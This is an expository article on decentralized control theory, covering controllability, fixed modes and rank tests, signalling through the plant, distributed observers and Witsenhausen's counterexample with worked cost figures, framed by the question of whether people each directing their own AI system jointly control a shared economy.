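# Decentralized control theory and the limits of many controllers with local information

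## Several controllers and one system: the terms and the question

Decentralized control theory is the branch of control engineering that studies systems steered by several controllers, each of which observes and acts on only part of the system. The standard example is a power grid, which *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control* (Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, 2012) uses as its opening example. The control centre at each generator has only local measurements, but its decisions can affect the whole grid. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) traces the subject to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who studied decisions inside organizations, and to the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, who studied systems that change over time.

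The theory bears on a question about artificial intelligence. If every person and organization has an AI system that does what its owner wants, do the people together control what happens to the economy and society they share?

### One controller and one number

Control theorists call the system being controlled the *plant*, whether it is a boiler or a national economy. Its *state* is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determine how the plant will evolve. *Inputs* are the quantities that somebody can set. *Measurements* are the sensor readings, which usually cover only part of the state and are seldom quite accurate. A *controller* is a rule that turns measurements into inputs. In the literature, a controller "knows" something if the rule may use it.

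Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, explained these terms to economists with economic examples. Government spending is an input, while consumption, the unemployment rate and interest rates are state variables. He also mildly criticized mathematical economics for somewhat ignoring unreliable measurements, which engineers had come to treat as normal.

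The smallest interesting plant has a single number x for its state and obeys

x' = x + u,

where x' is the rate at which x changes and u is the input. Think of x as the distance from where the plant ought to be. With u = 0 the distance feeds on itself: x grows as e^t, so a deviation of 1 becomes about 20 after three units of time. Now let the controller measure x and set u = −2x. The equation turns into x' = −x, and the same deviation shrinks to about 0.05 in the same three units.

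This is *feedback*, which means that the input depends on the sensor's measurements. The alternative is to calculate the inputs beforehand and apply them without measuring. For a starting value of 1, the schedule would be u = −2e^(−t), which works perfectly if the starting value is exactly 1. If it is 1.01, the error of 0.01 grows as e^t and after five units of time is almost 1.5, more than the deviation the schedule had to remove. Feedback corrects such errors because the input keeps responding to new measurements.

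### Modes, and what one controller can reach and see

Most of the theory concerns linear plants, x' = Ax + Bu with measurements y = Cx, where x, u and y are now lists of numbers and A, B and C are tables of constants. With u = 0, such a plant has certain patterns of motion, called *modes*, that keep their shape and only grow or shrink. A mode has the form v·e^(λt), where v is the shape, λ is the rate of growth, called the *eigenvalue*, and Av = λv. Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, which come in pairs and produce a spiral instead of a plain rise or fall.

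*Properties of LTI State-Space Models* (Oppenheim and Verghese, 2010) shows that when all the eigenvalues differ, every motion of the undisturbed plant is a weighted sum of its modes. The plant settles down from every starting point exactly when every eigenvalue λ has a negative real part. The one-number plant has one mode, with λ = 1, and the rule u = −2x moves that eigenvalue to −1.

With two numbers things can already go wrong. Take two rival shops, and let x₁ and x₂ be their sales above or below normal. Each shop loses as the other gains, and the town pays both the same subsidy u:

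x₁' = −x₂ + u,  x₂' = −x₁ + u.

Adding the two equations shows that total sales s = x₁ + x₂ obey s' = −s + 2u. Subtracting them shows that the gap d = x₁ − x₂ obeys d' = d, which does not contain the subsidy u. The gap therefore doubles about every 0.7 units of time, whatever the town pays. The town can bring total sales to any level it likes but cannot stop one shop from driving out the other.

The gap is an unreachable mode, one that the input cannot affect. A plant with no such modes is *controllable* (many textbooks prefer "reachable"), which means that some input will take it from any state to any other in finite time. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare prove that state feedback can place the eigenvalues anywhere, provided complex ones come in conjugate pairs, if and only if the plant is controllable. To see why controllability is necessary, suppose a nonzero row of weights w satisfies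 wA = λw and wB = 0. Then w(A + BF) = λw for every feedback table F, so feedback cannot move λ. For the shops, w is "first shop minus second shop" and λ is 1. If the town subsidizes only the first shop, its payments affect both the sum and the gap, so a single input can control both.

*Observability* is the matching idea for measurements. A plant is observable if its inputs and measurements over some interval determine its state. A town that records only total sales cannot determine the gap between the shops, however large it grows. A town that records only the first shop's sales is measuring half the sum plus half the gap, and because the two evolve at different rates, it can work out both from sales recorded over time. Oppenheim and Verghese warn that modes hidden from the input or from the measurements are especially troublesome when they are unstable, as the gap between the shops is.

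### Steering by an estimate

Sensors are noisy, and outside disturbances affect the plant. The classical approach assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and a quadratic cost, which is the expected weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. Under these assumptions, the best rule for a single controller has two parts. First, the Kalman filter estimates the state by running a copy of the plant's equations and correcting the estimate in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The controller then applies a linear rule, u = K × (estimate).

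The designer can work out K as if the state were visible without error, and can work out the filter without considering the costs. Control theorists call this the *separation principle*. For the plant x' = x + u, with equal weights on x² and u² over a long run, K is −(1 + √2), or about −2.41. A worse sensor makes the outcome worse but doesn't change K.

The principle is harder to prove than it looks. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, report that a common mistake in the early literature was to assume without argument that the controller's choices do not affect the size of the estimation error. The assumption needs an argument because a nonlinear rule might conceivably act on the plant in a way that makes the data more informative. This cannot happen in the usual discrete-time formulation. In continuous time, Georgiou and Lindquist prove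 the principle for rules that give the feedback loop exactly one solution for every possible noise path.

Intuitively, a controller with full memory has a record of its own inputs and can subtract their effect from its measurements, leaving a remainder that does not depend on those inputs. A second controller that lacks this record cannot do the subtraction, and much of the difficulty of decentralized control comes from this.

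Athans conceded that most successful applications of these methods up to 1972 were in aerospace, where the dynamics are simple and well understood compared with those of social and economic systems. The mathematics holds for any plant that fits the equations, but finding equations that fit an economy is a separate and much harder problem.

### Several controllers

Now number the controllers 1 to n. Controller i receives its own measurement yᵢ and sets its own input uᵢ, while all the inputs act on one state:

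x' = Ax + B₁u₁ + … + Bₙuₙ,  yᵢ = Cᵢx.

Ravi, Rosenthal and Wang (1995) set the problem up this way in *On Decentralized Dynamic Pole Placement and Feedback Stabilization*. They name electric power systems, transportation systems and "whole economic systems" as plants where dividing the control task is desirable. They mention economies only to motivate the theorems, which are about the equations.

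The *information structure* specifies what each controller knows and when, which the equations leave open. In the version that Mahajan and Mannan use, each controller has at least its own past measurements and inputs, and at most those of every controller. At the lower limit, the controllers share nothing. Between the limits, they may share their records with a delay or at intervals. If the delay is three days, then on day 13 each controller has the others' records up to day 10. If they exchange records once a week, then on day 13 each has the others' records only up to day 7, and it catches up on day 14.

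Controllers that share all their information immediately are equivalent to one central controller, since each holds the same record and can compute what the others will do. If they share less or share it late, dynamic programming, the standard method of central control, no longer works directly. A central controller can summarize its growing record as a belief about the state and plan from that. Controllers with different records have different beliefs, and the best action for each depends partly on what the others believe.

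Mahajan and Mannan illustrate the setting with two devices that transmit over one channel. Each device can hold one waiting packet and sees only its own buffer. A transmission costs c, a packet that gets through earns r, and if both devices send at once, neither packet gets through. For a device with the channel to itself, "send whenever you hold a packet" is a sensible rule as long as r exceeds c. If two devices sharing the channel both follow this rule, they lose 2c every time both hold a packet. To do better, they need a way to decide who waits, and the natural basis for that decision is information they share, such as the record of past transmissions.

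*Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) defines the *common information* at any moment as everything the controllers have shared up to then. Its design problem includes choosing both what the controllers share and how they act.

Having only local information does not always worsen performance, though. Mahajan and colleagues give an example with three possible states of the world, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. One decision-maker can tell only the first state from the other two, and the other can tell only the third from the other two, so neither can identify the second. Their best pair of rules has an expected loss of 0.3. The table of losses gives the same minimum for someone who always knows the state, because each decision-maker lacks only information that its own choice does not need. Whether missing information hurts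 depends on the plant and the loss function, and much of the theory consists of working out when it does.

### Teams and games

In both of these examples the decision-makers want the same thing. Mahajan and Yüksel, in *Team Decision Theory*, reserve the word *team* for controllers that share a goal and agree on the model, meaning which actions are available and how likely each disturbance is. If the goals may differ, the problem is a *game*.

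Teams are the easier of the two because their members can rely on whatever they agreed beforehand and need not divide the proceeds, according to Mahajan's (2014) lecture slides, *Decentralized stochastic control*. The remaining difficulty is finding the best joint set of rules. Suppose two offices both use an outdated file format. Neither gains by switching alone, so checking one office at a time reveals no improvement, even though both would gain by switching together.

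People who each direct their own AI system are closer to players in a game than to a team, because their aims differ. Limits on what a team can achieve still apply to them. If no set of local rules can stabilize a plant, people with different aims cannot stabilize it with local rules either. Likewise, if a team with certain information and powers cannot reduce a total cost below some level, rivals with the same information and powers cannot either. But a team may achieve things that rivals will not.

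### Three things that "control" can mean

Control theory distinguishes at least three abilities that people ordinarily treat as one and call "control", and the plant x' = x + u is enough to show how they differ.

Keeping the plant *stable* means preventing it from running away. Any rule u = −kx with k greater than 1 does that.

Reaching a *chosen target* requires more. To bring x to 5 and keep it there, the controller can use u = 5 − 2x, which turns the equation into x' = 5 − x.

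For each set of weights, only one rule has the *least cost*. With equal weights on deviation and effort, the best k is about 2.41, and it falls towards 2 as effort is weighted more heavily.

FBSwiki's *State Feedback*, a companion page to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, covers all three in one short chapter summary. There is little reason to distinguish them when a single controller has a controllable plant and a visible state, because that controller has all three. In other cases, a controller can easily have one without another. If the gap between the two shops closed by itself instead of widening, the town would have a stable pair of shops without doing anything, but it still could not choose which shop should be larger.

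Results about several controllers also concern particular abilities. Fixed modes, which no set of linear, time-invariant local controllers can move, determine whether such controllers can keep a plant stable. Witsenhausen's counterexample, the best-known puzzle in the field, is about cost alone. The same distinctions apply to the question about people and their AI systems. They might be able to keep a shared economy stable but unable to bring it to a condition they would choose, or able to do so only at a much higher cost than a single well-informed planner would incur.

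## Fixed modes: what no set of local controllers can change

A single controller cannot move a mode that its input does not affect or that does not appear in its measurements. When several controllers divide the inputs and measurements among them, they can also be unable to move modes that they could jointly control and observe. In *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems*, Wang and Davison (1973) named the modes that local feedback cannot move *fixed modes*.

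### The definition and the theorem

Take the plant with several controllers from the previous section,

x' = Ax + B₁u₁ + … + Bₙuₙ,  yᵢ = Cᵢx,

and let each controller multiply its measurement by a constant table of gains, uᵢ = Kᵢyᵢ. The plant then evolves according to the combined table

A + B₁K₁C₁ + … + BₙKₙCₙ.

A fixed mode is an eigenvalue that the closed-loop matrix has for every choice of the local gains K₁, …, Kₙ. Setting all the gains to zero leaves the plant matrix A, so every fixed mode is an eigenvalue of A.

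With constant gains, the input depends only on the current measurement. A *dynamic* controller also has memory, for instance a running estimate of the state. Wang and Davison's theorem covers dynamic controllers as long as they are linear and time-invariant, meaning that their rules do not change over time. No set of local controllers of this type can move a fixed mode. They can bring all the other modes arbitrarily close to any chosen values, provided complex values come in conjugate pairs. So they can stabilize the plant if and only if every fixed mode has a negative real part.

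Giving controllers memory cannot move a fixed mode, but it is often needed to stabilize the other modes. An upside-down pendulum with a motor at its pivot obeys, in suitable units, θ'' = θ + u for small angles θ, where u is the motor's torque. If the controller measures only the angle and sets u = −2θ, the equation becomes θ'' = −θ and the pendulum swings forever. A larger gain only makes it swing faster. A controller with memory can estimate the speed from successive angles and brake the motion. The pendulum therefore has no fixed modes, although no constant gain on the angle will bring it to rest.

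According to *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* (Alavian and Rotkowitz, 2017), Wang and Davison's 1973 proof skipped a step. Wang and Davison showed that adding memory to one part of the controller leaves every fixed mode fixed, and that a designer can move any single non-fixed mode to a chosen place. They then claimed the general result without carrying out the induction, which is not trivial. Alavian and Rotkowitz carried out the induction and extended the theorem to arbitrary information structures, in which each input may depend on any specified subset of the measurements.

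Their construction shows why the theorem holds. Small constant gains picked at random will, with probability one, move every non-fixed mode a little. If the designer switches these gains on one at a time, one of them must be the first to move an unstable mode. That gain connects one sensor to one input, so this pair can both observe and reach the mode. A standard single controller placed there can stabilize it, and the designer repeats the procedure until no unstable modes remain. *Stabilizing Decentralized Systems with Arbitrary Information Structure*, an earlier conference paper by the same two researchers, also requires that the new controller have no unstable modes that coincide with those still left in the loop, a precaution missing from the 1973 proof.

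All this assumes a designer who has a model of the whole plant and chooses every controller's rule. The controllers work separately only after that, each applying its rule to its own measurements. The theorem doesn't establish whether they could find suitable rules separately.

### The rank test

Nobody can try every possible set of gains. Anderson and Clements (1981) found a finite test, which Liu and Morse (2019), in *Structural Completeness of a Multi-channel Linear System with Dependent Parameters*, restate. Divide the controllers into two groups, S and T, either of which may be empty. Take the inputs of S and the measurements of T, and form the table

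[ λI − A  B_S ]
[ C_T    0 ]

where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rank of a table is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. An eigenvalue λ is a fixed mode exactly when, for at least one way of dividing the controllers, this rank is lower than the number of state variables.

Liu and Morse prove that the rank is too low exactly when λ would remain an eigenvalue even if S could base its inputs on the entire state and T's measurements could drive every state variable directly. Real local controllers have less power than this, so they cannot move λ either, and a low rank therefore means that λ is a fixed mode. The converse, that every fixed mode makes the rank too low for some division of this kind, is more surprising.

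If λ occurs only once among the eigenvalues, the rank is low exactly when the inputs of S do not affect the mode, the measurements of T do not reveal it, and inputs from S that grow as e^(λt) produce no matching response in T's measurements. If the controllers can jointly reach and observe the mode, then only S can observe it and only T can affect it, but S cannot pass the information to T by acting on the plant. An economic fixed mode would have to be a trend of this kind.

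The test is laborious for large systems because n controllers can be divided in 2ⁿ ways, which is 1,024 for ten controllers and more than a billion for thirty.

### Passing information through the plant

Let the plant have two state variables:

x' = x + u₁,  z' = −2z + u₂.

Without control, x grows and z decays. Controller 1 sets u₁, the only input that affects x. Controller 2 measures both x and z but sets only u₂.

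Suppose that controller 1 has no measurements. Then it has nothing on which to base u₁, and u₂ does not enter the equation for x, so the eigenvalue +1 is a fixed mode. For the rank test, put controller 2 in S and controller 1 in T. With λ = 1 the table is

[ 0 0 0 ]
[ 0 3 1 ]

which has one independent row, while the plant has two state variables. A central controller would have no trouble here, since it could use the rule u₁ = −2x from the one-number plant.

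Now give controller 1 a sensor for z. It still cannot see x, and z by itself has nothing to do with x. But the table gains a third row, (0, 1, 0), which raises its rank to two, and no other division of the controllers gives a lower rank. The mode is no longer fixed. One pair of rules that stabilizes the plant is

u₁ = −3z,  u₂ = x.

The equations become x' = x − 3z and z' = x − 2z. The eigenvalues are the roots of s² + s + 1, about −0.5 ± 0.87i, so every deviation dies out. Controller 2 makes z respond to x, and controller 1 reads that information about x from z. Control theorists call this *signalling through the plant*.

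The detour takes time. Starting from x = 1 and z = 0, x first rises to about 1.28 while z builds up, then returns to zero after about three units of time, overshoots slightly and settles. Other gains do better. For example, u₁ = −6z and u₂ = x − 2z place the eigenvalues at −1 and −2.

The two controllers must also agree on the code. If controller 2 uses u₂ = −x while controller 1 keeps u₁ = −3z, the characteristic polynomial becomes s² + s − 5 and x grows at a rate of about 1.79, faster than if both had done nothing. The example also assumes exact sensors and no penalty on inputs. Witsenhausen's counterexample covers the case with noise and penalized inputs, where signalling itself adds to the penalty.

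### Missing links and exact coincidences

With controller 1 blind, the mode was fixed because a link was missing. A plant can also have fixed modes with all the necessary links in place. Consider

w' = w + u₂,  p' = −p + u₁,  q' = −3q + u₁.

Controller 1 measures w but cannot act on it. Controller 2 can act on w but measures only p − 2q. Controller 1 can move p and q, but this does not signal the growth of w to controller 2. Suppose w grows as e^t and controller 1 pushes in proportion, with u₁ = ke^t. Then p follows as ke^t/2 and q as ke^t/4, so p − 2q is zero. Controller 2 has nothing to react to, and w keeps growing. Giving the controllers memory doesn't help as long as their rules are linear and time-invariant. If controller 2 measured p − 1.9q instead, the two parts would no longer cancel and the mode would no longer be fixed.

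According to Liu and Morse, Sezer and Šiljak drew this distinction in 1981. *Structurally fixed modes* result from the pattern of zeros in A, B and C, which shows which variables, inputs and sensors are linked. Changing the strength of the existing links may alter the values of these modes but cannot remove them. The remaining fixed modes depend on an exact match between parameters, such as the factor 2 in p − 2q. Liu and Morse regard the structural ones as the main practical concern, because the parameters of a real system are seldom known exactly and are unlikely to match perfectly.

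Matches are more plausible when one physical quantity appears in several places in the equations. Liu and Morse give the example of two identical inverted pendulums joined by a spring, where the pendulums' length and mass and the spring's stiffness each appear in several entries. They found conditions for systems with such repeated parameters, whereas Sezer and Šiljak had assumed that every nonzero entry could vary independently.

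If all the entries of the plant's matrices can vary independently, with no forced zeros, almost every plant has no fixed modes. This is encouraging for densely connected systems, but it rules out only exactly fixed modes, and a mode can still be very close to fixed.

### Rules that change with time

The cancellation in p − 2q depends on a signal that grows as e^t. Controller 1 can avoid the cancellation by giving one short push proportional to w. If p and q start at zero, both jump by the same amount, but q then decays three times as fast. One unit of time later, p − 2q is about 0.27 times the size of the push. If controller 2's rule accounts for the timing, it can work out what w was and act on it.

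Anderson and Moore showed in 1981 that time-varying local rules can eliminate fixed modes, and later researchers obtained similar results with periodic rules, sampling and rapid vibration. Gong and Aldeen (1997), in *Stabilization of Decentralized Control Systems*, report that these results left some confusion about which fixed modes such methods could remove. They settled the question by considering all rules, including nonlinear and time-varying ones, that compute a controller's input from the current time and that controller's own past measurements and inputs.

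Applying their result requires a graph with an arrow from controller i to controller j if the input of i affects the measurements of j. Two controllers belong to the same group if there is a path of arrows from each to the other. Gong and Aldeen's example has five controllers and the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 3→1, 3→4, 4→5 and 5→4. Controllers 1, 2 and 3 form one group, and 4 and 5 form another. Effects can pass from the first group to the second but not back.

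If each group pools its measurements and inputs and acts as a single controller, the modes that are still fixed are the *quotient fixed modes*, which Liu and Morse call "firmly fixed". Gong and Aldeen proved that local rules of some kind can stabilize the plant if and only if it has no unstable quotient fixed modes. If it has no quotient fixed modes, stable or unstable, local rules can also make deviations decay as fast as the designer wants.

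This is because members of a group can pass information to one another through the plant, so their separation does no harm to stability. Between groups, effects travel in only one direction. In the example, controllers 4 and 5 can treat effects from 1, 2 and 3 as an outside disturbance, which dies out once those three have stabilized their own part of the plant. But if 4 and 5 could not stabilize their part even by pooling all their information, the other three could not do it for them, because nothing that happens in that part affects their measurements. Gong and Aldeen also showed that the quotient fixed modes are exactly those that periodic rules leave in place, so if no periodic rule can stabilize the plant, no local rule of any kind can.

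In the plant with x and z, when controller 1 is blind, the graph has an arrow from 1 to 2 but none back. Neither controller can both observe and affect x, so +1 is a quotient fixed mode. Better computation or a different control rule would not change this. To remove the fixed mode, controller 1 needs a measurement that depends on x or that controller 2 can influence.

Liu and Morse stress the difference between structurally fixed and firmly fixed modes. The gap between the two shops in the previous section is firmly fixed but not structurally fixed, because it is fixed only if the subsidy helps both shops by exactly the same amount.

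The opposite also occurs. Take

w' = u₂,  q' = −q − r + u₁,  r' = q,

where controller 1 measures w and controller 2 measures q. A deviation in w stays as it is, with eigenvalue 0. If controller 1 responds with a steady push on q, then r builds up until it offsets the push, and q returns to zero. Controller 2 is left with no lasting sign of the deviation. Changing the strengths of the links makes no difference, so the mode is structurally fixed. But a push that keeps changing also keeps q moving, and a time-varying rule can use this to remove the mode.

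Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito (2021), in *Structurally quotient fixed modes*, combine the two ideas. They give a test for firmly fixed modes that follow from the pattern of links, and an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the system. An engineer can therefore check a large network for these modes, the hardest kind to remove, without knowing how strong its links are.

### When there are no fixed modes

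Corfmat and Morse (1976) studied *strongly connected* plants, in which all the controllers belong to a single group. If such a plant has no fixed modes, all but one of the controllers can use constant gains chosen so that the remaining controller can observe and steer the whole plant through its own sensors and inputs. In the plant with x and z, for example, once controller 2 applies u₂ = x, controller 1 can reconstruct x from how z changes and then stabilize the plant by the usual methods for a single controller.

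A strongly connected plant can still have a fixed mode. The plant with w, p and q is strongly connected, and a central controller could observe and steer all of it, but the exact cancellation gives it a fixed mode under linear, time-invariant local rules.

Saeks (1979) studied networks of separate parts, each with its own controller, in which the parts influence one another only through the outputs that their controllers measure and the inputs that their controllers set. He showed that such a network has no fixed modes beyond those that its parts have alone. So if each part is controllable and observable on its own, local controllers can stabilize the whole network, however strong the connections.

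The rank test explains why. For any division into S and T, the table already contains the inputs of S and the outputs of T, so connections that end at the inputs of S or start from the outputs of T cannot change its rank. That leaves only the connections from the outputs of S to the inputs of T. Because these run in one direction, they cannot lower the rank below what the separate parts guarantee.

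Two pendulums joined by a spring satisfy the assumption if each has a motor and an angle sensor at its pivot. The spring's torque depends only on the two angles and acts on each pendulum in the same way as the motor's torque. Two controllers with memory, each measuring only its own pendulum's angle, can therefore keep both pendulums upright for any spring stiffness. The designer needs to know the stiffness to choose the controllers' rules.

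Saeks' assumption is much easier to satisfy in systems of motors and springs than in most social systems. A neighbour's influence may enter where the local controller has no input, or it may depend on something the neighbour's controller does not measure. In either case the guarantee no longer holds, and the designer has to go back to the rank test.

### Movable in principle

The rank test gives a yes or a no, but the difficulty of moving a mode varies continuously. Suppose that controller 2 has only a weak influence on z, so that

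z' = −2z + 0.001u₂.

The mode +1 is still not fixed when controller 1 can measure z. But with u₁ = −kz and u₂ = ax, the product ka must now exceed 2,000 for stability, instead of 2, and must equal 3,000 to give the same eigenvalues as before.

The controllers can split the required gain in different ways. With k = 3 and a = 1,000, controller 2 must apply an input of 1,000 when x deviates by 1. With k = 3,000 and a = 1, an error of only 0.01 in the measurement of z makes controller 1 apply an unnecessary input of 30. Setting both gains near 55 is a milder compromise, but if the influence becomes a thousand times weaker still, both must exceed 1,700. Control theorists call modes that are close to fixed *approximate fixed modes*.

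Near-coincidences cause the same trouble. When controller 2 measures p − 1.9q, the fixed mode disappears, but only 2.5 per cent of a signal growing as e^t gets through, and small sensor errors could easily mask it.

The theorems also assume that inputs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose instead that u₁ must stay between −1 and 1. Once x exceeds 1, x' = x + u₁ is positive whatever controller 1 does, and x grows without bound. A central controller with the same input limit would also fail. But a controller that has to wait for information is at a further disadvantage, because an uncorrected deviation of 0.5 grows to 1 in about 0.7 units of time.

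A limit on controller 2's output can make the signal too small to detect. If u₂ cannot exceed 1 and its influence on z is only 0.001, then z, starting from zero, never rises above 0.0005, which a sensor with errors of 0.01 will hardly register. The plant passes the rank test, but in practice these controllers would work little better than if the mode were fixed.

### Adding communication

If the controllers cannot inform one another through the plant, they can use a communication network instead, but what they send over it matters. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Distributed Output-Feedback Control for Linear Multichannel Systems* that fixed modes may survive when each controller shares its measurements with its neighbours, even if the network connects all the controllers and they could jointly observe and steer the whole plant.

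Three controllers might be arranged in a line so that only the left one can act on an unstable variable and only the right one can measure it. If each controller sends its neighbours only its own measurements, the right controller's reading reaches the middle controller but not the left one. If each instead sends its current estimate of the whole state, the middle controller incorporates the reading from the right into its own estimate, which it then sends to the left.

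*A Class of LTI Distributed Observers for LTI Plants* (Park and Martins, 2014) shows when such estimates can succeed. Each observer in the scheme combines its own measurements with its neighbours' estimates. Some groups of observers can all reach one another over the network but receive nothing from outside the group. The joint measurements of each such group must be enough to determine every part of the state that does not decay on its own. If they are, all the observers can eventually learn the state. If any group fails this condition, no other scheme on the same network will work either, including nonlinear and time-varying ones. The proof treats the estimation errors as a plant that local controllers must stabilize, then applies the rank test to it.

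*Distributed Observer and Controller Design for Linear Systems* (2025) describes how controllers can get around the fixed-mode limit by exchanging information and making their estimates agree. To reduce communication, *Decentralized design of consensus protocols with minimal communication links* (2026) treats getting many agents to agree as a problem of stabilization by local controllers, and uses fixed modes to design rules that need only some of the neighbours' information.

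Zhao and colleagues consider controllers that share their estimates but keep their actions and rules private. Because a controller does not know the others' inputs, it cannot subtract their effects. It first estimates the parts of the state that it can from its own measurements, whatever the others do, then fills in the rest by moving its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates. If no controller can estimate some part of the state in the first step, agreement does not help, since they may all agree on the same error.

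Zhao and colleagues prove that the state and all the estimation errors still converge if the plant and this common error are stable together and the controllers adjust to one another strongly enough. Meeting these conditions requires designing all the controllers' rules together, although no controller needs to know another's rule during operation. So far, the only evidence that the method works in practice is a numerical example.

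When a system has unstable fixed modes, *A graph-informed regret metric for optimal distributed control* (2025) recommends that designers enrich the information structure before optimizing performance. Until the controllers have better information, there may be no stabilizing set of rules to optimize.

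## Witsenhausen's counterexample: two controllers, one goal and no shared memory

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which two controllers each act once and minimize the same cost. Unlike in the previous section's examples of signalling, the second controller's sensor is noisy and the first controller's input adds to the cost. The plant is linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic. Witsenhausen found a nonlinear pair of rules that beats every linear pair. Control theorists call his problem a counterexample because the best rule for a single controller under these conditions is linear, and it was natural to expect the same of two.

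### The problem

The state starts at x₀, a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 measures x₀ exactly and adds its input:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁.

Controller 2 then receives the measurement y = x₁ + v, where v is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and subtracts its own input:

x₂ = x₁ − u₂.

Both controllers aim to minimize the average of k²u₁² + x₂². The first term penalizes controller 1's input, and the second penalizes the error that remains after controller 2 acts. Controller 2's own input is not penalized, but it observes neither x₀ nor u₁. Most numerical work uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so x₀ is typically five times as large as the noise.

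The cost in Witsenhausen's problem arises entirely because the second controller does not know what the first measured. A single controller with a memory would achieve zero cost by measuring x₀, doing nothing at the first step and subtracting x₀ at the second. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, prove that the cost is also zero for longer chains of controllers if each receives the measurements of all earlier controllers.

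Each controller would also have an easy task if it worked alone. Without controller 2, controller 1 would cancel about 96 per cent of x₀, at a total cost of k²σ²/(1 + k²), or 0.9615. Without controller 1, controller 2 would estimate x₀ as 25/26 of its measurement and be left with an average squared error of 25/26, which is also 0.9615. (The two figures agree because kσ = 1 in the standard case.)

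Choosing the two rules together is hard, although either controller can easily find its best response if it knows the other's rule. Controller 2 calculates the average value of x₁ given y. For each x₀, controller 1 weighs the penalty for moving to each possible x₁ against the error that controller 2 would make there.

### The best linear pair

Suppose controller 1 scales the state, so that x₁ = αx₀. It removes the fraction 1 − α, at a cost of k²σ²(1 − α)². This is (1 − α)² in the standard case. The variance of x₁ is then 25α², and the best estimate from a measurement with noise of variance 1 leaves an error of 25α²/(25α² + 1). The total is

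(1 − α)² + 25α²/(25α² + 1).

If α = 1, controller 1 does nothing and the total is 0.9615. If α = 0, it cancels x₀ completely and the total is 1. Zhu and Başar show that whenever kσ = 1 and k is below one half, the minimum total is exactly 1 − k², which is 0.96 here. Two values of α achieve it, about 0.958 and 0.042. Controller 1 removes about 4 per cent of x₀ at the first value and about 96 per cent at the second, leaving the rest to controller 2.

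Neither linear rule improves much on doing nothing. Zhu and Başar show that the saving is a fraction k⁴, or 0.16 per cent. A linear rule that makes x₁ small enough to matter less also makes it harder to distinguish from the noise, while one that keeps x₁ large leaves the noise as harmful as before.

### Moving the state to agreed levels

Witsenhausen instead set x₁ to +5 when x₀ is positive and to −5 when it is negative. Controller 2 then only has to decide between two values ten units apart.

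Controller 1 has to move the state by the difference between |x₀| and 5. The average of |x₀| is σ√(2/π), about 3.99, and the average of x₀² is 25. Its cost is therefore

0.04 × (25 − 2 × 5 × 3.99 + 25) ≈ 0.404.

Controller 2 reads the sign of y. It makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds 5 in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million. Each mistake adds 10² to the cost, so the average increase is only about 0.00003. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) recalculated the total cost as 0.40425, less than half that of the best linear pair.

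Levels of ±4 are better still, because 4 is close to the average size of x₀ and controller 1 doesn't have to move the state as far. Its cost falls to 0.363, while mistakes now add about 0.002. Zhu and Başar give a total cost of about 0.3648 for the best two-level rule.

More levels reduce the cost further. Suppose controller 1 rounds x₀ to the nearest multiple of 7. It never moves the state by more than 3.5, and the average squared move is 7²/12, or 4.08, so its expected cost is about 0.163. Controller 2 picks the multiple of 7 nearest to its measurement. The noise exceeds 3.5 in magnitude with probability 0.00047, and each resulting mistake has a squared error of 49, which adds 0.023 to the expected cost.

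| Controller 1's rule (k = 0.2, σ = 5) | Cost of moving | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule (remove 4 per cent) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.000 | 0.404 |
| Move to +4 or −4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Round to a multiple of 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |

In the last three rows, controller 2 picks the nearest level. It can do slightly better by using the average of x₁ given y, which gives an intermediate value when the measurement falls between two levels.

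Computer searches have refined these staircases. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reports earlier findings that seven steps give the lowest cost and that slightly sloped steps do better than flat ones. A slope helps because controller 1 no longer moves the state all the way to the level. If it leaves about 4 per cent of the distance, a rough calculation for the steps of 7 shows the cost falling by about 0.006, even allowing for the extra uncertainty about x₁. Lu and Li's own search reached a cost of 0.1736. Specialized searches have reached about 0.167, with only slight improvements from one search to the next.

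### Steering and informing

Controller 1's input steers the state and also determines what controller 2 can learn from its measurement. With the staircase, controller 1 often moves the state away from zero, even though the aim is to end there. If x₀ is 5, for instance, controller 1 incurs a penalty to move the state to 7. The move makes sense only because controller 2 will identify the state as 7 and cancel it without penalty.

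Controller 1 signals through the plant, as in the previous section, but now signalling and steering place conflicting demands on the same input. If controller 2 knew everything controller 1 had known when controller 1 acted, the information would be partially nested, and a pair of linear rules would be optimal for problems of this type.

The second role makes the problem *non-convex*. In a convex problem, a weighted average of two solutions never has a higher cost than the same weighted average of their costs, so a search that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck above the minimum. In this problem, a staircase rule for controller 1 with levels at 0, ±7, ±14 and so on has a total cost of 0.186, and so does one with levels halfway between these. Averaging the two rules gives a staircase with levels only 3.5 apart. Controller 1's part of the cost is then just 0.041, but the noise causes controller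 2 to pick the wrong level 8 per cent of the time. If controller 2 still chooses the nearest level, the total cost rises to about 1.02.

The linear rules have the same defect. The cost is 0.96 at both α = 0.958 and α = 0.042, but it is 1.11 halfway between them, at α = 0.5, even if controller 2 adjusts to the new rule.

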